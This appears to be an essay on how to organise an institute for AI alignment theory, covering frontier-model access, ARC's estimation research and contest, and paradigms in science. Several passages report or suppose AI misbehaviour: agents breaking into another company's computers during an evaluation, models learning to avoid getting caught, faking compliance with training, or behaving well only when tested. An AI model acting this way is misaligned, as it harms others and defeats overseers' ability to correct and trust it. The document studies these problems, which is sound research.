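Outside researchers also face a subtler pressure, because they want to be invited back. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they stand by their findings and say no other redaction or edit removed anything important to their conclusions. They also say that the risk of deterring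 developers from inviting outside evaluators after future incidents influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. An institute that relied on company access for its whole programme would feel this pressure more strongly.

### Frontier models as instruments

A theorist who uses a frontier model as a tool faces few of these obstacles, because she can usually buy the access she needs. The remaining question is how much the model can help her.

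Access to frontier models may already help a great deal in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts from a model the company had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The collection had not been independently verified, and OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. A Lean check establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what the manuscript claims.

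That limit matters in alignment theory because the hard part is often finding the right statement to prove. If a model proved the conjecture that ARC hopes to use to define mechanistic interpretability, theorists would still have to decide whether the conjecture captures what they mean by explaining a network. Such a model would help most in areas where researchers agree on definitions, such as the mathematics of wide networks, and least in agent foundations, where they disagree about what an agent is.

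The evidence on experimental research is thinner and less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who knew the questions well, rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Two papers are a very small sample, the original authors may have been partial to their own approaches, and developers have released stronger models since. But the results are consistent with McCandlish's summary of METR's November findings, which says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

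If this division of labour holds for a few years, a small group of theorists could run many more experiments without hiring many more engineers. The group would then be limited mainly by its judgement about which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. That would strengthen the case for spending an institute's money on people who are good at choosing problems, whichever science the institute takes as its model.

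Outsiders who buy access are still at a disadvantage, since the model behind the 722 manuscripts was available only inside OpenAI. A theorist at the company may use a better tool for months before a university colleague can use anything comparable. She also doesn't have to send unpublished ideas to another organisation's servers. An institute can keep its ideas in-house by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though the model will be some months out of date.

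### Is access the bottleneck?

Greenspan compares the situation to sciences in which researchers pool their money for an instrument that no group could afford alone, such as a large telescope or the particle accelerators at CERN, the European physics laboratory. She would like scientists to build something similar for AI, which would need some of the companies' data and models. She expects the benefits to both sides to outweigh the companies' reservations. The pilots of November 2026 partly support her view, since companies did give outsiders access, though only after a serious incident and on terms that the companies largely set.

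The telescope is an imperfect analogy for access to frontier models because an AI company may own both the model and the only instrument that can observe it. Astronomers or their institutions own their telescopes, and nobody owns the stars. A company can also withdraw a model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it, whereas astronomers can observe the same star again next year.

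The best evidence that theorists need the newest systems is that some behaviours get stronger as models improve. The effect in the insecure-code experiment, for example, was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and hardly appeared in weaker models. A theorist restricted to models of GPT-2's scale could easily have missed it.

But Epoch AI's table also shows how quickly this argument can become outdated. A 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4 on the capabilities index and GPT-4.1 scores 137.6, both far below the 151.6 of the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Anyone who wants to explain the effect today can look for it in a more capable model whose weights can all be inspected. A delay of four to eight months matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a model next week, but much less to a theorist whose explanation will take three years.

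Better access would also do little for theories that don't yet work on small trained networks, including ARC's, or for any theory whose mistakes researchers can still find on a laptop.

The weak point in the case for open-weight models is that they come without their training history. A theory of how goals form has to explain how they developed during training, but finished weights show only the result. Some developers may also have trained their open models partly on the outputs of closed ones (distillation). A model trained this way could act like the well-behaved system it imitates but have acquired its dispositions differently, so a theorist who treated the two as equivalent could draw the wrong conclusion about both.

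A group could test how much access to frontier models matters by working out an explanation on an open-weight model, writing down what it implies for a frontier model, and checking that prediction through the frontier model's API, which needs no special permission. If such predictions usually succeed, open models are good enough for most purposes. If they fail repeatedly, and more often for newer models, lack of access is holding the theory back. The test won't work for behaviour too rare to catch by sampling, or for a model that can tell it is being tested, and these are among the cases that worry safety researchers most.

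Lack of access to frontier models is probably the main obstacle to research on the goals that models acquire in large-scale reinforcement learning. On present evidence, it is not the main obstacle for learning mechanics, singular learning theory, ARC's programme or agent foundations. Mechanistic interpretability is an intermediate case, because researchers can develop and test its methods on open-weight models but need access to a closed model to establish what is going on inside it.

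### Contracts, security and freedom to publish

An institute that depends on company access for its research has to negotiate for it, and can draw on the autumn's agreements. Its contract should specify which models and levels of access it covers, and for how long. The Transluce agreement leaves decisions about further access to OpenAI, but Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's protection against having a result redacted because it is unwelcome is also worth insisting on. For theory, a founder should also ask for the right to return to a preserved checkpoint later and for a date after which the institute may publish its full evidence, both of which the auditors needed less.

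Security would be harder to reconcile with a hybrid institute's ties to universities. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and they work on its premises using its devices. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having company staff watch embedded teams at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A permanent researcher might accept such terms, but a doctoral student needs a thesis that examiners can read in full, and cannot wait a year for a company to approve it. Visitors from other universities, whom many institutes depend on for new ideas, would be excluded from the work. Location would matter too, since somebody who has to work on site in San Francisco could rarely attend a seminar in London.

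Taking money from frontier companies raises a similar difficulty. In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with these companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. An institute could adopt the same rule and still depend on a company, because access is valuable and the company can decline to renew it. Agreements with two or three companies would help, provided none is exclusive.

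If open-weight models are good enough, the institute needs none of these contracts. It can spend the money on computers, on engineers who keep large models running, and on training medium-sized models and saving every checkpoint. Students can take part in all of the work and publish all of it. Some security is still necessary, because open models are no longer harmless. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. If the institute trains such a model to misbehave in order to study how misbehaviour arises, it should keep the result on isolated machines. It would also have to decide for itself when a finding is too dangerous to publish, whereas an institute with a company contract partly leaves that decision to the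 company.

Most lines of alignment theory can proceed without company access, so it is cheaper to build the open institute first and attach a small group to work inside companies. Permanent staff should fill that group, so that nobody's degree or next job depends on a redacted paper. If the companies later withdraw access, the institute loses that group but its other work continues.

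## How quickly alignment theory finds out whether it is right

An institute must decide which of its researchers' ideas to support for another five years, so it matters how soon they can find out that an idea is wrong. In alignment theory, this can take anywhere from an afternoon to longer than a typical research appointment, depending on which of three checks a theorist uses.

Proving or disproving a formal claim doesn't require running a model. If a theorist claims that a training method can never produce a certain failure, a colleague can try to prove the claim or construct a counterexample. A counterexample may turn up within an hour, while a long proof can take months. Either one settles the formal claim, but real networks may not satisfy its assumptions.

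Theorists can test whether a theory holds outside the mathematics by taking measurements on a trained network. For example, a theorist might predict how a small network's errors will change as training continues, and an experiment can show within hours or days whether the prediction is right. The result covers only the networks in the experiment, so the theorist has to argue that it extends to others.

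Alignment theory is ultimately about how future AI systems will behave, and nobody can observe those systems yet. Once they exist, people may discover a mistake in the theory only through the harm it causes, and if a system has escaped human control, they may not get a second attempt.

### Looking for a story in which the plan fails

In a 2021 essay, *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, described how he gets feedback without experiments. He proposes a scheme for training an AI, then tries to find a plausible story in which the scheme goes badly wrong. If he finds one, he changes the scheme or drops it. The story doesn't have to be likely, as long as nothing known about AI rules it out.

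*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the same year by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, applies the method to an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. The owners want to train an extra component, a "reporter", to say honestly what the guarding AI knows, including whether the diamond is still there. The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases where people can work out the right answer.

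In the failure story, the reporter instead learns to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. Its answers match the honest ones on every training example. Then a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of a camera. The guarding AI has the information that the diamond is gone, but the reporter answers that it is safe because a person would believe so. The story exposes a problem with the scheme before anyone has trained a network.

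For similar reasons, ARC plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, nobody could feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If a network's weights hid the workings of a dangerous behaviour in a similar way, a method that looked only at the finished weights might miss it.

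This way of working is fast and cheap, but it can reject a scheme that would have worked because of a failure that was possible but would never have happened, and it can spare a bad scheme because nobody thought of a story in which it fails. A small group of people who have talked to each other for years may share blind spots, so the method depends on outside critics more than a method based on measurement would.

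### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has a target that a computer can help check. ARC conjectures that an algorithm can estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

To see what the algorithm has to match, suppose a researcher runs a network on n random inputs and averages the results. If the outputs have standard deviation σ, the typical error of the average is σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. For a rare event the relevant output is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. If its probability is p, the typical error as a fraction of p is about

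1/√(np)

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event with a relative error of 10% requires 100 million samples, in which the event would occur 100 times on average. With one million samples, it would occur once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would not occur at all.

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In ARC's illustration, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If a researcher can tell from the structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. It would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe by sampling, but only about three million to see each condition about once. Estimating each condition's probability to within 10% would take about 300 million runs.

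The principle allows the algorithm to use an explanation of the network, of a length at most proportional to the number of weights. ARC's first formulation had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring good answers to questions chosen at random. If c is the question, μ(c) the true average, σ²(c) the variance of the output and G(c) the algorithm's estimate, then the requirement is

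E[(G(c) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E[σ²(c)]

where E is the average over questions and ε sets the precision. The right-hand side is the squared error that a researcher would expect from 1/ε² random samples. The algorithm may take about as long as running the network that many times.

ARC also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", a term it has not defined formally. Roughly, the algorithm must never treat the inputs it has examined as representative of the rest. Suppose a network takes 30 binary digits as input, its known structure suggests an average output of zero, and it outputs 1 on all of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count only the hundred tested inputs, out of about a billion possible ones, and estimate about one in ten million unless it had an explanation for the pattern. This caution is useful for safety because a model may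 behave well in tests only because it is being tested.

The principle is only that an algorithm can match sampling, since some of what a network does may be effectively random, with no structure to exploit. ARC hopes that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Both ideas are conjectures, and the second depends on the first, but researchers can test them by comparing the algorithm's errors with those of sampling at equal compute.

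### Random networks and tiny trained ones

ARC has had the most success with random objects. Besides its method for wide untrained networks, it found one for estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the right side of all of a set of random planes. The same approach works for some other problems, including estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

Training makes the task much harder. In 2025 ARC made substantial progress on two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer is trained, but it did not fully solve the problem. In January 2026 ARC's *AlgZoo* offered other researchers a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

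*AlgZoo* says the field is not close to understanding these networks fully. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposes the more modest target of estimating a network's loss without samples, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. He reports that even this can be surprisingly difficult. In a discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC can't yet succeed even with the simplest networks, though he thinks nobody else's methods can either.

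Researchers can learn very quickly whether a proposed explanation works, because the networks fit on any laptop and sampling gives a clear standard to compare it against. Finding an explanation takes much longer. After years of work, a group may know exactly how far it is from its goal but not whether its approach is bringing it closer.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC opened this part of its work to outsiders through a contest. Contestants receive the weights of untrained networks and estimate the average output of each neuron in the final layer, using any method that stays within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The method with the lowest score wins. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, calculates the score by multiplying the method's mean squared error by the share of the budget it used, counting any share below one half as one half.

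ARC knew that its own methods broke down in deep networks and hoped that contestants would improve them. It strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced the first main round for 18 June. The networks in that round were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, four times as deep as in the warm-up.

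Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods of the first round tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant's unofficial survey of the published entries, attributes this to error building up in simple versions of ARC's layer-by-layer method. Later layers neither shrink nor magnify the error in the average, so it accumulates over all 32 layers. A more detailed version from the organisers improved accuracy by a factor of 46 at 4 layers but only 1.3 at 32, where it also became unstable. An even more detailed version ran out of memory.

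*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) was one of the strongest published entries. It scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, a 4.2-fold improvement on the reference score of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ from ordinary sampling. It runs the network on a fixed set of directions spread very evenly through the input space, instead of on random inputs. Although the method involves no randomness, it infers the average from the inputs it has tried, so it would probably not count as mechanistic. A contest can measure accuracy precisely, but someone still has to judge whether an accurate method is the kind ARC needs. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* therefore provide for a separate prize for the method that most improves its understanding.

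The organisers made the second round's networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The change is reasonable for research because ARC's theory concerns wide networks, but a win for ARC's approach would now be weaker evidence than a win in the first round. Early in the second round, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reported a score of 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ on public test networks, about 25% better than its baseline, for a blend of three parts structural estimate to one part sampling. Several teams in the first round also found that structural estimates worked better as an aid to sampling than as a replacement for it.

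These scores are provisional because the organisers will rank the final entries on new networks, in case contestants have fitted their methods too closely to the public ones. The first round's leaders had errors around a hundred times smaller than those of the published entries, but did not explain their methods. Submissions to the second round closed on 17 October, and by 12 November ARC had not posted the results of either round.

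The contest doesn't refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithm, not the best that people would find in one summer. But it is unwelcome evidence, because many competent people, using a great deal of AI assistance, did not manage to confirm the expectation for deep networks. ARC learned this within about three months of stating its firm expectation, and few theorists in any science get evidence that soon.

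### Which parts of ARC's plan anyone can test

The contest covers only the beginning of ARC's plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), written by an ARC researcher in a personal capacity, explains the rest. ARC wants to detect structure as a network acquires it, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the network until the estimate is acceptably low. The parts of this plan differ greatly in how soon anyone could discover that they don't work.

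| Part of the plan | State in 2026 | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating average behaviour without sampling | Works for some random networks | Comparison with sampling, often within hours |
| Finding structure during training and using it | No non-trivial case fully understood | Continued failure on small examples |
| Dealing with real-world data | Specific technical questions, mostly not attempted | Measurement, once somebody has a method |
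| Specifying what behaviour to reward | Very little recent work | Tests that ARC expects to be years away |
| Detecting good results that have the wrong cause (optional) | No precise conjecture | No test until somebody states one |

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a series of posts on obstacles to the plan, and ARC lists them on its site. His objections center on real-world data. A language model that completes "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a fact about the world. Nothing inside the network explains why that fact is true, so anyone explaining the network has to take it as given. But if they can also take it as given that the model behaves well when asked to, their explanation will miss the deception it was supposed to reveal. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC would decide which facts can be taken as given.

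He also worried about wasted effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search for the best explanation could then exhaust its resources deriving the theory of gravity, which the model never used, before reaching anything relevant to safety.

ARC now tries to separate what a model has learned about the world from the computation it performs with that knowledge. It is willing to learn facts about the world from samples because nobody has shaped nature to fool its testers, whereas training may have shaped a model to do so. The distinction is sensible, although the two parts may be hard to separate in a large language model. It also makes ARC's theory easier to test. If the theory fails to explain a network whose task involves no outside facts, ARC can't blame the failure on facts that have no explanation.

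Chess is one such task. Christiano expects a successful explanation of a chess program to predict how often the program will win from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would. If the program sometimes chose to play badly, the predicted chance of winning should fall in those games, even though the explanation would contain nothing a person could read as an intention.

By late August 2026, Christiano had returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than an even chance. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and says that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant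 chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

He calls this bet "falsifiable", which is true only in a loose sense. The matching sampling principle is the claim that a suitable algorithm exists, and no number of failed attempts to find one can disprove it. A proof that no such algorithm exists would, but nobody has one. In a year, ARC can realistically learn only that capable people have made little progress on small trained networks, and then decide to stop. An institute that wanted the same discipline would have to agree in advance on what counts as "little progress", because the researchers deciding whether to stop will also be the ones who most want to continue.

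### Automated researchers and fast measurement

When a measurement is quick, AI agents can repeat it far more often than people can. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated alignment researchers had mitigated all ten failures they were asked to address. Agents suit this kind of task because they can change something, measure the failure again and keep the changes that help. They have done less well on open-ended questions. When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on such questions, the original authors rejected the agents' answers.

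ARC wants to use the same advantage for theory. It encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked, partly to see how far repeated improvement on a clear metric could go. In the first round, each team could submit up to 50 entries a day. ARC is also recruiting someone to lead the automation of its own research.

People and agents can also cheat quickly on a fast metric. ARC warned contestants from the start that the program that counted their arithmetic could be hacked. For the second round, the organisers banned several methods of calculation that the program would miss and capped entries at ten a day. People also review the suspicious submissions that the automatic checks can't settle. An institute that used automated researchers would need similar precautions. Without them, its researchers might produce hundreds of apparent improvements in a week, most of which raised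 the score without improving anything else.

Alignment has a more serious version of this problem. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, it may learn either to behave well or to avoid getting caught. The measured rate of misbehaviour falls in either case. A fix can therefore pass a measurement in a week without showing which of the two the model learned, and this becomes more likely as models get better at recognising tests.

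### Solving a problem before it appears

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2021 essay, *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, that ordinary experiment and trial and error are not enough for alignment, and that researchers have to find other ways of knowing that they are right. Most scientists study something that already exists or that they can produce in a laboratory, and most engineers can build a prototype, watch it break and build a better one. Alignment researchers, however, are trying to solve a problem posed by systems that nobody has built, and they need the solution before those systems appear.

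One reply is that present models already show much of the problem. When Shimi wrote, the most worrying failures were largely hypothetical, but OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's computers during an evaluation. Christiano says a model that does this to obtain reward could become one that would try to take over a government without any conceptually surprising change, because the same kind of behaviour could scale up. He also says his 2016 description of how advanced AI might look fits the systems of 2026 well, and he expects smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI than in the past ten years.

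This reply weakens Shimi's argument about problems more than his argument about solutions. Researchers can now observe reward-seeking and covert behaviour, so a theory of how they arise has real cases to explain. But a fix that works on today's models might fail on more capable ones. Christiano himself thinks that very capable models may learn to pretend to comply with their training however developers design it, and no experiment on a weaker model can rule that out. He also doubts that watching current methods fail will suggest better ones, which is partly why he wants to develop new methods in advance.

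Researchers can narrow the gap by making predictions about models that don't yet exist. A group could start now, at almost no cost, by publishing what its theory implies for the next generation of models and waiting for their release, which takes months at the current pace. For example, correctly predicting that training on insecure code would affect GPT-4.1 more strongly than GPT-4o would have been much stronger evidence for a theory than explaining the result afterward. A run of correct predictions would be good evidence that the theory will hold for the next model, but weaker evidence that it will hold for one far more capable than any before it.

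### The speed of each line of work

The waits in this table are rough estimates for a competent group that already has the models it needs. The last column compares only the speed and clarity of the answers.

| Line of work | Most useful check at present | Typical wait | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning mechanics | Numerical predictions for newly trained networks | Days to weeks | Laboratory physics |
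| Singular learning theory | Proofs, and measurements at successive stages of training | Months for a proof, days or weeks for a measurement | Mathematical physics with a laboratory nearby |
| Computational mechanics | Search for the predicted states in a model's activations | Days to weeks | Laboratory physics, when the process is known exactly |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Changing an activation and observing the effect | Hours to days, but much longer to agree on what it means | Cell biology |
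| ARC's programme | Proofs, and comparison with sampling | Hours for a comparison, months for a proof | Mathematics with numerical experiments, as in parts of theoretical computer science |
| Agent foundations | Proofs and counterexamples | Days to months, but perhaps decades to learn whether the theorem applies to real systems | Mathematics for the theorem, physics at very high energies for its relevance |

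Most lines of work in alignment theory produce answers faster than their reputation suggests. After three years, a reviewer could judge learning mechanics by whether its predictions had come true, and ARC's work on estimation by whether its methods had beaten sampling on harder networks. Mechanistic interpretability produces results just as quickly, but a reviewer would have to allow for two laboratories seeing the same effect and explaining it differently.

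The case for long appointments is clearest in agent foundations, because its theorems may be proved many years before anyone knows whether they matter. A founder could reduce the risk of supporting irrelevant work by asking researchers to name, at the start, a feature of a real system that would make their definitions inapplicable. If they can't name one, reviewers will have little to judge the work by except the elegance of the mathematics and the researchers' reputations.

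## What the lack of a shared paradigm means for an institute

Reviewers who can judge only by elegance and reputation are worse off than a committee of physicists, who at least agree on which theories and methods a competent candidate must know. Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks this agreement. If they are right, some rules that work in a mature science, including those for hiring, may work badly in an institute for alignment theory.

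### Kuhn's account of a field without a paradigm

The term "paradigm" as used here comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A paradigm begins with an achievement that other researchers take as their model. Newton's *Principia*, for example, gave physicists laws of motion and gravity, a mathematical way of applying them, and many problems to try them on, such as the tides and the orbits of comets. Researchers who accept a paradigm stop arguing about its foundations and work on the problems it supplies, which Kuhn called normal science.

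Before a field has its first paradigm, several schools compete, each with its own idea of what the subject is about. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) describes two problems that Kuhn saw in this. Members of every school have to keep restating their fundamentals, because readers from other schools don't accept them. And since the schools have different goals, it is hard to tell whether the field as a whole is making progress. Individual researchers may do excellent work, but researchers from other schools can seldom build on it.

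### Measuring agreement

Kuhn argued from history and did not measure agreement. Lodahl and Gordon measured it in a 1972 survey, described in Pfeffer's *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (1993). They asked professors and department heads in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science, in 20 departments by Pfeffer's account, to rank seven fields by how far their members agreed on laws, theory and method. The seven were those four plus biology, economics and psychology. Physicists and sociologists gave much the same answers. Physics and chemistry came top, followed by biology, economics and psychology in the middle, then sociology, and political science last.

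The ranking seems to reflect more than the fields' reputations. When Lodahl and Gordon asked about teaching, the social scientists also reported less agreement than the physical scientists on what courses should contain and what a graduate degree should require. Later researchers found much the same order when they measured the length of dissertations, reasoning that people who share a vocabulary need fewer words, and when they counted the longest chain of prerequisite courses. A scale built from such indicators correlated above 0.8 with the survey results.

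Evans and colleagues worked from the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles published between 1991 and 2011. If p(w) is the share of a discipline's text made up by the word w, and V is the number of different words in the text, their measure of consensus is

1 − H / log V, where H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

H, the entropy of the text, is highest when every word is equally common. The consensus score is then 0, and it rises as researchers concentrate on fewer words. The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences, and physics scored highest. Sample size may explain part of the gap, because longer texts contain more rare words, which tends to raise the score. For 2009 to 2011, the physics text was about 17 times as long as the sociology text.

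The sociologist Stephen Cole complicated this picture by separating a science's core, the knowledge in its undergraduate textbooks, from its research frontier. He found agreement in the core, but at the frontier he found few differences between disciplines from opposite ends of the scale. In one study, described by Stevan Harnad, Cole and his colleagues took 50 grant proposals each from chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics, half of them successful, and sent them out for a second round of review. Cole concludes from this and other research, in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, that reviewers agree so little because scientists in every discipline agree little about new work.

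If Cole is right, the main thing alignment theorists lack compared with physicists is a core of textbook knowledge. Two physicists who disagree about dark matter can still check whether a student understands quantum mechanics. Alignment theory has no textbook accepted across the field, although researchers in learning mechanics and singular learning theory can draw on the cores of physics, statistics and algebraic geometry.

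### What low agreement costs a field

Pfeffer, who studies organisations at Stanford, worried about his own discipline. He argues that low agreement weakens a field in ways that keep agreement low.

Fields with less agreement are also funded differently. Lodahl and Gordon found that the physical sciences were much better funded than the social sciences, even after allowing for the size and quality of departments. The most distinguished physical science departments had three times the funding of weaker ones, compared with one and a half times in the social sciences. Pfeffer and his colleagues found that in fields with less agreement, grants from the US National Science Foundation depended more on having someone from the applicant's university on the advisory board. This gives researchers a reason to spend time on connections instead of research.

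Departments in low-agreement fields also had less freedom from their university's central administration, and in English universities their heads had less authority. These departments changed heads more often, presumably because the heads had more conflicts to manage. Researchers in low-agreement fields were also more likely to work alone. Pfeffer thinks this makes agreement still harder to reach, since large collaborations across universities are one way of settling technical disputes.

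Most of this evidence is correlational. Physicists also need more expensive equipment than sociologists, so they would get more money however much they agreed with each other. The findings on grants and department heads are harder to explain this way, and they matter most to a founder.

Pfeffer thinks that elites often impose agreement on a field. In his view, a close network of like-minded people took over the powerful positions in economics and political science and enforced its standards on everyone else. Political scientists came last in the 1972 survey, but they then adopted many of the economists' methods and assumptions, and by 1993 Pfeffer considered political science one of the more unified social sciences.

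A field can unite in this way around a wrong theory and still win larger budgets. Pfeffer accepts that "theoretical tyranny" is a danger. The danger is greater in alignment, where people may learn that a theory was wrong only after relying on it.

He thinks rival theories do little harm as long as researchers agree on the fundamental questions and on how to resolve disputes. He lists five things researchers in a field may disagree about, and expects almost no progress if they disagree about all five. The table applies his list to two lines of alignment theory. The entries are rough judgements based on how researchers describe their own work.

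| Matter of possible disagreement | Learning mechanics | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions are important | Mostly agreed | Agreed in outline |
| How to define and measure the main quantities | Mostly agreed for loss, weights and gradients | Open, and the main subject of research |
| Which methods to use | Experiment and calculation | Mostly proof |
| Which theoretical model to start from | Several, often compatible | Several, often incompatible |
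| How to decide between approaches | Numerical predictions | Agreed for proofs, open for definitions |

Neither line is as badly off as Pfeffer feared. Agent foundations is the weaker case, because proofs cannot settle which definition is right.

### What agent foundations researchers are trying to define

Self-modification shows why researchers in agent foundations still lack the definitions they need. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid can rewrite its own program, but will do so only if it can prove that the new version is safe. If both versions reason by the same formal rules, the old one must prove that whatever the new one proves is true, and therefore that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself. Researchers therefore need a definition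 of trust that is weaker than proof but strong enough to rely on.

Abram Demski, who worked on this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, calls it the tiling agents programme. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he asks more generally when one intelligence can trust another. This covers both an AI system deciding whether to trust its successor and a person deciding whether to trust an AI system. He thinks confusion about concepts such as human values is holding back progress in AI safety, and he calls clearing it up "deconfusion".

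The research group Dovetail uses Kuhn's term for a similar reason. Its *Pre-paradigmatic* says that agent foundations has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm. Many of Dovetail's own research problems are therefore searches for a definition. The organisers of AFFINE, a network for agent foundations, go further and say that researchers cannot yet state the core problems satisfactorily, so normal science on them cannot start.

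Alignment theory covers such different topics that an expert in one could be a beginner in another. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited about 35 people to a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The topics included decision theory, causality and logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

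### How agent foundations lost its main home

MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, and prioritized more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and, according to its end-of-year update for 2024, began to turn to public awareness and governance in 2023. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI made this change because its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development.

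The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results soon enough. Senior leaders praised the team's work but decided against giving it a different focus or letting it continue as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds.

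More than a month later, Demski had no funding. The decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and then he had to look for grants and jobs. He asked readers to support him with small monthly payments, partly because he would rather not keep justifying his work in grant applications.

An adviser to the team wrote in comments below the June newsletter that its members had not settled on a leader or an agenda, and that the most likely first step was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several of them but received relatively little, and people continued to apply separately.

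By 2026 the subject had regular meetings again. The Carnegie Mellon conference was the third in its series, and AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* offered a month of free board and lodging near Prague, with Demski among the mentors. Small organisations have also appeared, including AIXI Labs, whose founders work from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A month's seminar can bring newcomers into the subject, but it does not pay them for the rest of the year. An organisation built around one model of an agent can offer salaries, but mainly to people who think that model is the right starting point.

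### Whether to want a paradigm soon

AFFINE's organisers think the field needs a "holistic paradigm", and that solving the well-defined problems now available will not produce one. They also think incentives discourage open-ended research, which is hard to explain to outsiders while it is under way. They would like to build a hub that supports several research organisations.

Others worry that an early paradigm would narrow the problem. If alignment theorists had agreed in 2013 that an agent is anything that maximises a fixed measure of success, they would have had clean theorems and a good textbook. But they would have seen a language model that plays a helpful assistant in one conversation and a villain in the next as a defective agent, and such models are now one of the main things a theory has to explain. Learning mechanics could narrow the problem in the same way, because a theory of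 coarse averages may predict a model's loss very well but be no help in understanding a failure that occurs once in a million cases.

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, Greenspan's proposal for growing big science from small collaborations, also favours keeping a mosaic of research cultures. In alignment theory, this might mean that mathematicians, physicists and interpretability researchers keep their own standards of good work and exchange results where useful. This would protect the field from settling on a bad definition, but it could also let each group ignore criticism from the others, which is close to Pfeffer's complaint that organisation theory had become a "weed patch".

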